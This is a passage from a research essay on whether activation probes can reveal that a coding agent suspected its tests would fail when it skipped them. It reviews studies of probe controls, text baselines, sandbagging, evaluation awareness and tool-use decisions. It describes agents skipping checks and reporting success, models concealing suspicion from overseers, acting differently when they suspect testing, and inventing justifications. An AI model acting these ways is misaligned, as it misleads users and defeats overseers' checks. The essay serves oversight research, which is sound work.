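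The labels disagree in two of the four possible cases:

| | Suite would fail | Suite would pass |
|---|---|---|
| Model forecasts a failure | Both labels indicate failure | Model wrongly expects bad news |
| Model forecasts a pass | Model is wrongly confident | Both labels indicate a pass |

If the forecasts are right in 900 of 1,000 runs, a perfect detector of real failures would also match the forecasts in those 900. A probe could therefore get a high overall score by tracking either the forecasts or the real failures. Only the 100 runs where the forecasts are wrong can be used to tell which one it tracks.

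Cases where the agent wrongly expects a failure are more useful than cases where it is wrongly confident. When a wrongly confident agent gets a high failure score, the probe may have detected either a feature of bad code that the agent overlooked or a suspicion missing from the agent's forecast. When an agent wrongly expects a failure, the patch is fine, so a probe that tracks real failures should give it a low score. A high score suggests that the probe is tracking the agent's mistaken expectation. Such an agent could also be willfully blind, since it would be avoiding a result it expects to be bad.

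Cox and colleagues' results include a version of this test, because they labeled each example with the model's own answer, right or wrong. On the anachronism questions, Qwen 2.5 3B was right 78.8% of the time, while the probe predicted its answers with an AUROC of 0.996. If the errors were split evenly between yes and no, a probe that perfectly detected the correct answer would have reached only about 0.79 at predicting the model's answers. The probe must therefore have predicted most of the model's wrong answers too. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction also often flipped the model's answer.

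This is good evidence that activations can reveal a model's answer, even a wrong one, before the model states it. But those models had been asked the question and were about to answer it, whereas nobody has asked the coding agent whether the test suite will fail.

Cases where the model wrongly expects bad news may be too rare to study unless researchers create them. Sarfati and colleagues inserted one fabricated, misleading article into the material for each of 489 forecasting questions. For 81% of the questions, the model adopted the false evidence and openly cited it. Researchers could similarly give the coding agent's project a note that a module's tests are broken when they actually pass. The probe might only detect the note, so researchers would need to compare the probe with a predictor that sees only the text.

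### Can researchers trust the forecast?

Asking for a forecast may create the expectation it is meant to measure. A copy asked "Will the suite pass?" might reread the patch and notice a bug that the original agent never considered. To limit this, researchers can make the copy answer immediately, without written reasoning.

Sarfati and colleagues tried this with Eternis-Forecaster 32B, a model trained to predict events. They inserted an empty reasoning section after the prompt to make the model give its answer and confidence right away, then compared these with its answers and confidence after reasoning freely. The immediate answer matched the most common reasoned answer on 67% of questions in the main test set, and on 64% and 56% in two sets of a different kind. Average confidence on each question was nearly the same either way, with a rank correlation of 0.90 in the main set and 0.87 and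 0.78 in the others.

Sarfati and colleagues conclude that forecasts are largely fixed before reasoning begins. Their evidence supports this more strongly for the confidence than for the answer, which changed on a third or more of the questions. They report that stated confidence tracks how hard a question is, so the model may form an early estimate of the question's difficulty and still change its forecast later. But reasoning improved accuracy by 1.9 percentage points in the main set and corrected 4% of the wrong immediate answers.

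This evidence comes from the model's outputs, not from a probe. It supports using immediate forecasts as labels, at least for questions where reasoning changes little. If the coding agent needs to trace its patch to see a problem, the copy should perhaps be allowed to reason exactly as much as the original had.

A forecast can also be an inaccurate report of what the model expects. When Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B how confident it was, its stated confidence was no better than chance at predicting whether it would answer correctly on four of six datasets. Forecasts from such a model would be close to useless as labels. A model that conceals its suspicion from users might also conceal it from researchers, and a probe trained on its forecasts would then learn to predict what the model reports rather than what it suspects.

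Training on true results and trusting the probe over the model's stated confidence might seem to avoid these problems. Sarfati and colleagues' results for the smaller Eternis-Forecaster 8B seem to support this approach. When this model stated a confidence of 0.93, it was right only 70% of the time. A probe trained on whether its answers were correct gave scores much closer to the actual rates. Sarfati and colleagues infer that overconfidence is "less a failure of self-knowledge than of self-report".

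The probe was trained on thousands of known outcomes, so it could have learned that forecasts of a certain kind come true 70% of the time and scored them at 0.7, even if the model was entirely sure of them. A table that converted each stated 0.93 into 0.70 would also correct the overconfidence, but it would not be evidence of what the model privately believed. The probe ranked forecasts no better than the model's stated confidence did (AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758). Its correction makes the forecasts more accurate, but it can misrepresent what the model expects.

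Another of their experiments is more favorable to the probe. They removed one news article at a time from the prompt and found 460 cases where this moved the model's stated probability by more than five percentage points. In 107 of them, the written reasoning showed no change beyond ordinary variation, but a similar probe's output still moved in the same direction as the stated probability in 78.5% of those cases. Removing an article can't change the event, so the probe was responding either to how the model interpreted its evidence or to the missing text itself. A probe trained on true results can therefore carry some information about the model's expectations, but researchers would have to compare its output with forecasts to check how much.

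### Predicting success from the question alone

Much of the research on probes and correctness uses true results as labels, and it shows how well a probe can predict correctness before there is an answer to examine. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues recorded the activations of six open models just after they had read a question and before they wrote anything. For the probe's direction, they took the difference between a model's average activations on questions it went on to answer correctly and its average on those it got wrong.

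After training on trivia questions, this probe predicted success on new trivia with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.83, depending on the model. It also worked on some subjects it hadn't been trained on. For questions about which country a city is in, its AUROC was 0.73 to 0.88. The researchers also trained a classifier on a separate model's numerical summary of the question's text. This classifier beat the probe on trivia for five of the six models but did worse on the city questions, with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.71. That suggests the activations contain information about the model's own abilities that is hard to get from the question.

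The probe failed on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, where its AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.60. No other method did well on it either. Probes trained on narrow datasets generally pointed in different directions, and Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that some had picked up cues specific to a dataset. A direction that represents the model's expectation of being right on trivia may therefore not represent it on other tasks, and debugging is probably closer to a math problem than to naming a country.

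The best hint that this probe measured confidence comes from models that sometimes answered "I don't know". Training counted these answers as wrong, like any other mistake, but the probe tended to give those questions even lower scores than questions the models tried and failed to answer. The models seem to decline when the signal is very weak. A very weak signal is therefore closer to the model expecting to fail than to it merely being wrong, although it concerns what the model knows, not what a check would find.

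Probes can also find a strong signal on coding problems before the model writes an answer. Di Cicco tested Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on 444 programming problems and read the activations at the last token of each prompt. A probe on these activations predicted whether the model's first attempt would pass the tests, with an AUROC of 0.881. Longer problems tended to be harder, and length alone predicted success with an AUROC of 0.657. After Di Cicco removed the part of each activation that length could predict, the probe still reached 0.842.

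No code existed yet, so the probe must have relied on the problem and on how well this model handles problems of that kind. A probe on the coding agent could do the same and score well without any information about the patch.

A programmer may reasonably expect a failure just because concurrency bugs are hard to fix, and an agent might too. But the agent's activations can also reflect that a task involves concurrency when the agent has no expectation about the tests. If the probe is measuring expectation, its score should track the model's forecasts even among tasks of similar difficulty.

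### What coding agents represent about their patches

The research closest to the coding agent is *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, by Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026). They ran two open-weight models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Laguna-XS.2, on 1,231 software tasks from two benchmarks, SWE-Bench-Verified and SWE-Bench-Pro, with up to ten attempts per task. This produced 22,714 runs with a median length of 52 steps. In each run, they recorded the residual stream at every fifth token the agent wrote.

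They also saved the code after every edit, ran the benchmark's tests on it, and used the result to label every token until the next edit. Separate linear probes predicted four properties of the current code. All attempts at the same task went into either the training data or the test data. The AUROCs below are for the best of five layers.

| Property of the current code | Laguna, Verified | Laguna, Pro | Qwen, Verified | Qwen, Pro |
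|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parses or compiles | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Passes the benchmark's tests | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Fails fewer tests than at the start | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Breaks a test that passed at the start | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.79 |

The signal was usually weakest in the first layer and strongest in the middle ones. The values for parsing on SWE-Bench-Verified are low because over 92% of the labels there were positive, so the probe had few failures to learn from. The last row is the most relevant to a skipped test suite, because running the full suite is how an agent would learn that it has broken something elsewhere.

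The probes also worked on a benchmark they hadn't trained on. The best AUROCs there for predicting whether the tests would pass were 0.65 to 0.78, a drop of roughly 0.04 to 0.09. The signal is therefore not specific to one set of tasks, though all the runs used the same agent software. The result also provides little evidence about whether a probe trained on runs where the agent checked would work on runs where it didn't.

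These labels are the actual results, so a score of 0.83 means that the activations help predict whether the code works. That score is possible even if the agent expected nothing, because at least three other kinds of information could help the probe.

These agents ran tests as they worked, and every token up to the next edit kept the same label, including tokens after a test run. A probe reading an agent's activations after a failed test could therefore detect the error message, which already shows that something is wrong. Suspicion about a suite the agent hasn't run must exist before the agent sees any such output.

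Another is how far along the run is. Every task begins with a problem to fix, so the code fails the benchmark's tests until the agent makes a successful edit. Suppose that 40 of 100 readings come before any edit, and that half of the other 60 come from code that passes. A probe that detected only whether the agent had edited anything would get an AUROC of 0.79. These proportions are invented, but they show that a probe could score close to the results in the table without any information about whether the edits were good.

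The third is task difficulty. Keeping all attempts at a task together prevents the probe from memorizing which tasks the agent fails, but it can still learn what hard tasks generally look like.

Silva and colleagues ran a control in which they shuffled the labels at random and retrained the probes. The AUROC fell to about 0.50, as it should. This rules out errors in the procedure that would let the probes score well even on meaningless labels. However, shuffling breaks the link between the labels and everything else, including difficulty, test output and the stage of the run, so the AUROC would have fallen to about 0.50 whichever of these the original probe had relied on.

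In their look-ahead experiment, the probes predicted whether the code would pass some number of steps later. This partly addresses the problem of test output, because an agent can't have seen the results of an edit it hasn't made. For Laguna-XS.2, the AUROC for the current code was about 0.77 on SWE-Bench-Verified and 0.82 on SWE-Bench-Pro. It fell to about 0.55 and 0.65 at 25 steps ahead, and to 0.52 and 0.60 at 50.

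Silva and colleagues call this a "latent programming horizon", meaning that the agent anticipates code it has yet to write. Task difficulty could explain such a weak signal equally well, since an agent is less likely to have working code at any later step of a hard task. The median run also had only two edits, so the code 25 steps later may be code the agent has already written.

The same data would allow a stricter test. Researchers could keep only the readings taken after an edit and before the next test output, and compare different attempts at the same task. The task's difficulty would be the same for every attempt, so if the probe still ranked working patches above broken ones, it would have to be using something about the patches or how the agent wrote them. Silva and colleagues have made the runs public, so others could try this.

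There is some reason to expect a signal to remain. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested whether activations predict correct answers better than the visible text does. Across different questions, a classifier that used the text did about as well as one that used the activations. But the activations still carried a signal when the comparison was between two answers to the same question. For the coding agent, researchers would also need a forecast from a copy of each attempt, to see whether the probe's ranking follows what the model expects or only how good its patches are.

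## Checking that the probe reads the model and not the prompt

Comparing attempts at the same task rules out task difficulty as the explanation for a high probe score, but other explanations remain. A probe on the coding agent might have memorized the runs it was trained on. It might also detect a comment expressing worry in the code, or that the project handles payments. Each of the usual controls rules out only some of these possibilities, so a study needs several.

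### Random labels

The oldest of these controls shows whether a probe could have succeeded by memorizing. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For what they called a control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which it kept wherever it appeared, and trained the same kind of probe to predict that instead. Since the random labels follow no rule, a probe can get them right only by learning them word by word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

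A linear probe got 97.2% of the real labels right and 71.2% of the random ones, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A probe with an extra layer of its own, a small neural network, got 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes did about equally well on the real labels, but the network could learn almost any labels, so its success is weak evidence about ELMo. The control also affected which layer looked best. Accuracy was slightly higher on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but selectivity was higher on the second.

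Low selectivity means that researchers can't tell whether a probe relied on irrelevant features, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research. The probe may still have found something. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions even that conclusion about low selectivity, because measuring selectivity assumes that activations carry no information about the random labels. If the activations identify the word, they also help to predict its label. One probe in that study appeared least selective on a control task, although other tests had suggested the opposite.

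For the coding agent, the direct equivalent would be to give each task a random label that all attempts at it share. This wouldn't reveal much if the probe is tested on new tasks, because memorized labels are useless there. Shuffling the labels among attempts at the same task is more informative. If copies of the agent forecast a failure in eight of ten attempts, the shuffle keeps those eight labels but assigns them to attempts at random. A probe trained on the shuffled labels can learn which tasks look hard but nothing about individual attempts. If it scores 0.76 and the real probe scores 0.80, most of the real probe's success comes from recognizing which tasks look hard.

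*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used this kind of control for a different problem. Its probes predicted whether transplanting an internal state from a model's written reasoning would succeed. Transplants of early states succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only a state's position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled within each position. The real probes' AUROC was higher by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, so they had detected more than position.

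### A baseline that sees only the text

A probe can pass these tests and still detect only what anyone could read in the transcript. To check for this, researchers train a text-only baseline, a predictor that gets the same text as the model but none of its activations. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes a common version, which turns each prompt into word counts, gives more weight to rare words, and trains the same kind of classifier as the probe on those counts.

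A probe's accuracy can seem less impressive when compared with a baseline that uses only the text. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a probe identified which of ten emotions a text described with 63.6% accuracy. With shuffled training labels, accuracy fell to 10.6%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. But a classifier using word counts reached 54.6%. The probe therefore beat the word-count classifier by only 9 points, compared with 53 points over shuffled labels.

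A probe's advantage over word counts depends on what it is built to detect. For sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found that probes beat word counts by only 0.01 to 0.03 in AUROC on Gemma-3-12B and 0.03 to 0.08 on Llama-3.1-8B. For positive or negative sentiment, *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports a larger gap, with an AUROC of 0.97 from activations and 0.83 from words, because word counts don't capture the meaning of phrases such as "not bad".

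In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) credits a probe only for its margin over the strongest of four text-based baselines. One probe predicted whether a model would refuse a question or answer it wrongly, before the model wrote anything. Its accuracy beat the best baseline by 7.4 percentage points on Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 on Gemma 2 2B, but by only 2.2 on Llama 3.2 3B, which was within the normal variation between test runs. A probe for whether Qwen3-1.7B would answer correctly had a margin of about three points or less, also within that variation. Kazei adds that even a useless probe would tend to score slightly higher than the baseline, because the probe's score is the best from 29 layers and the baseline's is the best from only four versions.

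A baseline can also be too weak. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, the baseline for toxic language had an AUROC of 0.836 with 500 labeled examples and 0.904 with about 5,000. The same probe on the same model would look better against the first baseline.

For the coding agent, the text baseline should get the entire transcript up to the token where the probe is applied. *Why2Speak* (2026) found that probes beat a text baseline modestly before a model reasoned in writing and substantially afterward, but that baseline got only the input text. Some of the later advantage may therefore come from information that a reader could find in the written reasoning. Word counts also can't be used to trace a function call, so a stricter baseline would be a second language model that reads the transcript and estimates whether the tests will fail.

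Even a strict baseline can't completely separate the model from the text. The model computes its activations from the text, so anyone with a copy of the model could reproduce them. If the probe beats the baseline, that shows only that the information is easier to get from the activations than from the text with that particular baseline.

### What the agent should have suspected

The baseline and the probe correspond to the legal standards for negligence and willful blindness. A text-only baseline trained on actual test results estimates what a reader of the file should have suspected. The probe is meant to estimate what this particular model did suspect. Comparing them gives four possibilities:

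| | Probe indicates suspicion | Probe indicates no suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| **Text points to a failure** | The agent probably suspected it, but the probe may be detecting only the text | The agent seems to have missed a visible warning, which is at worst negligence |
| **Text gives no warning** | The agent may have suspected something that a reader would miss, or the baseline is too weak | Nothing suggests that the agent suspected a failure or should have |

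When the text and the probe both point to a failure, the agent may still have suspected one. If a comment in the code warns that a function breaks in leap years, an agent that expects a failure because of the comment does suspect one, even though any reader would too. But the probe adds little in such a case, because a court could reach the same view by reading the transcript.

The cases where the probe and the baseline differ are more useful for testing the probe, provided researchers have forecasts from copies of the agent. For this test, they should train a second baseline on the same forecasts as the probe, so that the probe doesn't have an unfair advantage in predicting them. Suppose the probe and this baseline disagree in 150 of 1,000 runs. If the forecasts agree with the probe in 120 of those, the probe has information about the model's expectation that the baseline lacks. If they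 agree with the probe in only 75, the probe is predicting them no better than the baseline, which uses only the text.

Researchers could also give the same transcripts to two models and train a probe for each. Any difference between the models' forecasts then can't come from the text. If the difference between the probes' scores correlates with the difference between the forecasts across many transcripts, that would be good evidence that the probes reflect the models rather than the text.

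### Removing the words that give the answer away

An agent may write "I'm not sure this handles empty input" and then skip the tests. A probe that detects this remark has only found a suspicion the agent stated. Removing such remarks prevents researchers from mistaking it for an unstated one.

*The Illusion of Intent* tested probes for malicious intent and found that their AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 once the most predictive words were removed. Guessing would score 0.5, so the probes were now ranking the prompts in nearly reverse order, possibly because the remaining words misled them. The study recommends testing with pairs of harmless and malicious prompts that share a vocabulary.

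*Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, a 2026 study of leakage, tested probes for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), sycophancy and bias. The researchers filtered out textual evidence of these behaviors, including system prompts (instructions given to a model before the conversation) and the model's written reasoning. Such filtering is already standard when evaluating monitors that read a model's output. With the evidence removed, the probes' AUROC fell by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

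The researchers also trained models to show a behavior without ever putting it into words. Probes on these models detected bias only weakly, with an AUROC of 0.58 compared with 0.74 in the unfiltered tests. Their AUROC for sandbagging was close to chance, at 0.51 compared with 0.89.

This result is discouraging for detecting willful blindness, because an agent that avoids a check for a bad reason may well leave that reason out of its transcript. But it doesn't show that the models had no relevant internal state. A model trained to do badly may use a different mechanism from one told to do badly, so a probe built for the instructed model might miss the trained one. The trained model may also do badly out of habit, without anything like a plan for a probe to find.

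Researchers can control for a telling remark in the coding agent's transcript in two ways, which test different things. They can leave the remark in and ignore the activations at its tokens, but the model carries information forward, so the remark can still affect the activations at the decision point. Or they can delete the remark and run the model again on the edited text. If the probe's score then falls, the probe may have depended on the words, or the model may have lost its reason to expect a failure.

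A new forecast from a copy of the model, made without the remark, can help distinguish these explanations. If the copy still puts the chance of failure at 80% but the probe's score drops, the probe was relying on the words. If the forecast and the score fall together, the remark may have made the model suspicious.

### New facts and matched cases

A probe may also work only on the kind of fact it was trained on. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) tested a published truth probe that had been trained on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France", with no negations. When they added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", its accuracy on common facts dropped from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even though they let it train on other negated sentences. The probe had learned to detect something that correlated with truth in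 the original data rather than truth itself.

Kazei moved probes for correct answers between three sets of factual questions without retraining them. On Llama 3.2 3B, the probes kept about 81% of their advantage over always guessing the most common outcome, but transfer collapsed on the Qwen and Gemma models. For the coding agent, researchers could train a probe on test suites and then test it on other checks, such as whether a customer record is missing or a file contains an outdated setting. If the probe worked only on test suites, it might be detecting buggy code rather than the model's suspicion.

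The check should also vary in ways unrelated to the expected answer. An expected failure often comes with high stakes, negative language or an alarming topic, and a probe might detect any of these. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) found that probes could recognize high-stakes conversations considerably better than a classifier based on word statistics. Activations therefore carry information about severity that a text-only baseline may miss. Severity is a particularly awkward confound here because, in Tafveez's benchmark, it had the largest effect on whether models inspected.

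Deception probes have had similar problems. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) warn in *Position* that such probes may respond to high-stakes vocabulary, villainous characters, role-play or negative sentiment. They tested two published probes on honest text that kept such misleading features, so every alarm was false. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), which examined eight earlier probes, emphasizes that the mix of training data affects how well a probe separates the intended concept from others.

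A probe that reads only the prompt can still have a plausible AUROC. Suppose that 70% of the runs with an expected failure involve payment software, compared with 30% of the runs with an expected pass. A probe that detected only payment software would have an AUROC of 0.70. If researchers matched the runs so that payment software was equally common in both groups, the probe's AUROC would fall to 0.5.

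Matched versions of the coding task can isolate each alternative:

| Version of the task | If the probe detects an expected failure | If it detects something else |
|---|---|---|
| The same bug in a payment system and in a hobby game | Similar scores | Higher score for the payment system (severity) |
| A sound patch in a project whose notes complain about unrelated budget cuts | Low score | High score (negative tone) |
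| A sound patch in software for reporting medical emergencies | Low score | High score (alarming topic) |
| A request to write a test that fails until someone fixes a known bug | High score | Low score (unwelcome news) |

In the last version, the agent has done its job if the test fails, so it can expect a failure without expecting bad news. An expectation probe needs to detect only the expected failure.

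Studies of emotion show one way to write such versions. *AIPsy-Affect* (2026) removed the threat or loss from emotional scenes but kept the characters, setting, objects and sentence structure the same. *Negative Before Positive* (2026) compared good and bad news with the same neutral text, so that topic and phrasing couldn't explain the difference.

Researchers would still need a forecast for every version, because a model might think a bug is more likely to trigger a failure in payment software, where tests are often stricter. In that case, a higher probe score would be correct.

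### Suspicion of being tested

A coding agent in an experiment might suspect that the task is a test of its behavior, because a planted bug, an easy check and a note about a broken module could all look staged. If the runs with expected failures look more staged than the others, a probe could score well by detecting the staging. An agent that suspects it is being tested may also behave differently, for instance by running a test suite it would otherwise have skipped.

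Some evidence suggests that models represent this kind of suspicion, known as evaluation awareness. In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) built probes for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct from the difference between its activations in testing and deployment contexts. Their best probes from six training sets had AUROCs of 0.642 to 0.829. The probe they chose for further work had an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.584 for prompt length, 0.598 for the number of special characters and 0.517 for random directions. It classified 100% of the prompts in a safety test about insider trading as test-like, and 94.2% in one about sandbagging.

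These scores may overstate what the probes detected. Nguyen and colleagues picked each probe's layer by its performance on the same questions they used to report its AUROC. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, later found that a classifier using word counts could separate the testing and deployment examples in that question set with an AUROC of 0.993. The testing examples were mostly multiple-choice questions, while the deployment examples were real user requests. Noël notes that the comparison isn't fair, because the word classifier trained on labels from the set and the probes didn't. Still, any probe that responds to the format could do well on the set.

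Noël also varied the wording used to build such probes while keeping the tasks identical. Across 36 combinations of wording on four sizes of Qwen2.5, the correlation between the probe's score and model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94. Depending on the wording they chose, researchers could have concluded that larger models were more or less aware of being tested. The same could happen with expectation probes, so researchers should ask the copies for their forecasts in several ways.

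*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) separated the effects of format and context on a probe of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The probe was trained to distinguish benchmark questions from ordinary user requests. It classified 94.5% of ordinary requests as tests when they were rewritten in a benchmark format, and it classified none of the conversational prompts from an evaluation dataset as tests. After training on all four combinations of format and context, the probe classified only 7.2% of the rewritten ordinary requests as tests and identified all of the conversational test prompts.

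That improvement suggests that better training data can fix the problem. However, the conversational test prompts used to train and evaluate the probe came from the same dataset, so the improved probe may have partly learned to recognize that source. The evidence would be stronger if the probe also worked on prompts from new sources.

An agent may have such a suspicion without saying so. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found probes that distinguished test prompts from deployment prompts with an AUROC above 0.7 in all six open-weight models they studied. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's outputs showed no sign of evaluation awareness, and the probe's score barely correlated with what the model wrote. But the test and deployment prompts came from different datasets, so Devbunova's objection applies here too.

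Existing probes are not reliable enough for researchers to measure evaluation awareness and subtract its effect. It would be safer for them to make some tasks look staged and others ordinary, with expected passes and failures equally common in both groups. They could then ask one copy of the model whether the test suite will fail and another whether it is being evaluated. A probe for the model's expectation about the suite should track the first answer even when the second changes.

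### When a reading counts as a belief

A probe that passes all of these controls has found information in the model that correlates with the model's expectation, but the internal state it reads may still not be an expectation. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for calling such a state belief-like, each of which is a matter of degree.

Accuracy means that the state should usually be right about things the model can be expected to know. If a patch contains an obvious syntax error, the coding agent's activations should indicate that the tests will fail. The agent's suspicions about harder patches can sometimes be wrong without violating this condition.

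Coherence means that the probe's readings should be consistent with each other and should hold when a statement is rephrased. If "the suite will fail" scores high, "the suite will pass" should score low. The readings should also obey the laws of probability. A suite fails if any of its tests fails, so a model can't coherently give one test a 70% chance of failing and the whole suite only 50%.

Uniformity means the same method of reading the state should work across subjects. A probe that detects expected failures in date handling but not in networking would be hard to trust on a new project. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge some weak evidence against uniformity, since earlier researchers found different truth directions even for positive and negative statements about cities. They treat uniformity partly as a practical condition that better methods of reading activations might satisfy.

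The use criterion requires the model to rely on the state when producing its output. A probe's score can't establish this, although steering can help test it. Herrmann and Levinstein argue that neither accuracy nor coherence is enough alone, because many properties other than belief can satisfy them. For example, "most people believe this" is often accurate and fairly coherent, but it isn't the same as the model believing it.

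A language model might keep track of what is true because that helps it predict text. Herrmann and Levinstein make this point against the argument that a model only predicts the next piece of text, so it doesn't really know anything. They say this argument confuses what a system was trained to achieve with how it achieves it. For example, evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet people form true beliefs because these are useful. Their reply shows only that models could have beliefs, and some researchers doubt that they do.

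A more practical objection is that words such as "intention" are too vague to guide an experiment. Gupta and colleagues point out that the same behavior can come from a real internal goal, role-play, an ambiguous instruction or a trained habit of finishing the task. Their objection applies most strongly to the agent's reason for skipping the test suite. The agent's expectation about the result is easier to define, because the suite either passes or fails and a forecast can be a number.

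Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, argue for attributing beliefs based on behavior alone. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, they asked for 16 different outputs, including probabilities, bets and decisions. They then tested whether a single number, inferred from some of the answers, could predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of outputs correctly about 80% to 95% of the time. They were much less accurate for weaker models.

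This supports using forecasts as labels, particularly since capable models' stated probabilities were relatively good measures of their inferred beliefs. But Smolin and Wilder also found that a model's beliefs changed meaningfully as it reasoned, which is another reason not to let a copy reason for longer than the original did.

Their method also depends on asking the model questions. A capable model might give coherent answers about a test suite when asked, even if it hadn't estimated whether the suite would fail while it was writing its final report. An estimate that the model would have formed only if asked can't be the reason it skipped the suite. One could still say that the model believed the suite would fail, in the everyday sense in which people believe many things they aren't thinking about.

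## Separating what the model expects from its decision to check

The coding agent may expect a failure while it writes its report, but that expectation is separate from its decision to skip the test suite. An action probe, which is trained on whether the agent skipped the suite, can look like a good detector of suspicion even if it detects only the decision.

In the earlier example, an agent suspects a failure in 300 of 1,000 runs, and skips the suite in 80% of those runs but only 20% of the others. A probe that perfectly predicts skipping gives a high score to 80% of the runs with a suspicion and 20% of the runs without one, so its AUROC as a detector of suspicion is 0.80. But among the 380 skipped runs, which are the ones that matter, it gives every run the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5.

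A study therefore needs both an expectation probe and an action probe. Researchers should also test the expectation probe on runs where the agent made the same decision, so that it can't succeed by detecting the decision.

Much of the published research measures something else again, which is whether the model needs to check at all:

| What the activations may encode | Where the label comes from | For the coding agent |
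|---|---|---|
| Need | Whether the model gets the answer wrong without the check | It can't reliably tell whether its patch works |
| Expected answer | A forecast from a copy of the model | It thinks the suite will fail |
| Decision | What the model does next | It is about to report without running the suite |

An agent's need to check is easy to confuse with its expectation of failure, because an agent that suspects a failure usually has a reason to check. But an agent that thinks failure is 20% likely is exactly as unsure as one that thinks it is 80% likely. If each guesses the more likely result, each has a 20% chance of being wrong. They need the check equally, so a perfect probe for need would give them the same score, even though only the second suspects a failure.

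Researchers have mostly probed for the answer a model expects in settings where it couldn't decline to check. When models could choose whether to use a tool, researchers have mostly probed for whether the tool was needed and whether the model would decide to use it.

### How early the decision appears

Decisions are fairly easy to read from activations. In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) trained probes to predict from the prompt alone what a model would eventually do, such as decline to answer a question. The probes made predictions only when their confidence was high, which was for 15% to 83% of prompts, depending on the dataset. Their predictions about declining were right over 90% of the time. But the probes failed to predict whether the model would get a multiple-choice question wrong, which Ashok and May attribute to the model's lack of the necessary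 knowledge. A probe might similarly predict that the coding agent will skip the test suite even when the agent's activations contain nothing about the result.

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) found signs that reasoning models decide whether to call a tool before they start writing out their reasoning. They gave two open-weight models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, requests from two benchmarks. Some requests called for a tool and others didn't. Just before the first word of reasoning, a probe predicted whether the model would call a tool with an AUROC above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark. The AUROC dropped early in the reasoning and was close to 1 by the end. The early prediction matched the one at the end more than 80% of the time, so the reasoning may have changed the decision in some of the other cases.

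Some of the requests came without a suitable tool, and a probe could do well by detecting that in the prompt. Steering provides stronger evidence that the direction affects the decision. Esakkiraja and colleagues took the average activations before a tool call, subtracted the average before a response without one, and added or subtracted the difference while the model ran. At full strength, this changed 11% to 79% of the models' decisions when they reasoned first. A direction from an unrelated true-or-false task changed none. However, they steered the models during the reasoning as well as before it, so the experiment doesn't show that the models had decided in advance.

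The models often wrote a justification for the decision that steering had caused. When a user asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, Qwen3-4B normally searched right away. When steered away from the tool, it questioned whether the city needed a state and then asked the user for more information. On one benchmark, two language models judged cases where steering had made Qwen3-4B call a tool. They agreed on 58 cases, and in 53 of those they found that it had invented facts or intentions to support the call.

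The coding agent's stated reason for skipping the test suite, such as the change being small, could be just as unrelated to the cause. A probe could help because it doesn't rely on that reason.

### Signs that a tool would help

The activations can also indicate whether a model needs a tool. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, built a benchmark of tasks such as doing arithmetic, looking up facts and working out what a piece of code will print. They had each model answer without tools and labeled the tool as necessary for that model if it got the answer wrong. A linear probe on the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model wrote anything, predicted these labels with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96 across six models.

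The probe did more than separate easy tasks from hard ones. Its AUROC was still 0.83 to 0.91 among tasks of medium difficulty, which the models solved only some of the time. Without retraining, its AUROC was lower, at 0.68 to 0.80, on six other sets of questions that called for a search engine.

Sun and colleagues conclude that models already know when they need tools but fail to act on it. But their labels record actual results, so the probe learned to predict when a model would fail, whether or not the model expected to. The probe may have relied on surface cues, such as whether a calculation involves trillions or is as simple as 20 + 20. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that the probe is independent of such cues.

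Their models also had the opposite problem from the coding agent, mostly using tools too often. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. A more relevant failure occurred when Sun and colleagues told Llama-3.1-8B to reason before acting about whether it needed a tool. Its accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2%, and it wrote that it would call a tool but never produced a valid call.

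A model can fail to make a check that it seems to intend, even when a probe detects the intention almost perfectly. *ASA* (2026) explains that a tool call goes through only if the model writes an exact string in the required format, and the intention to use a tool doesn't guarantee that string.

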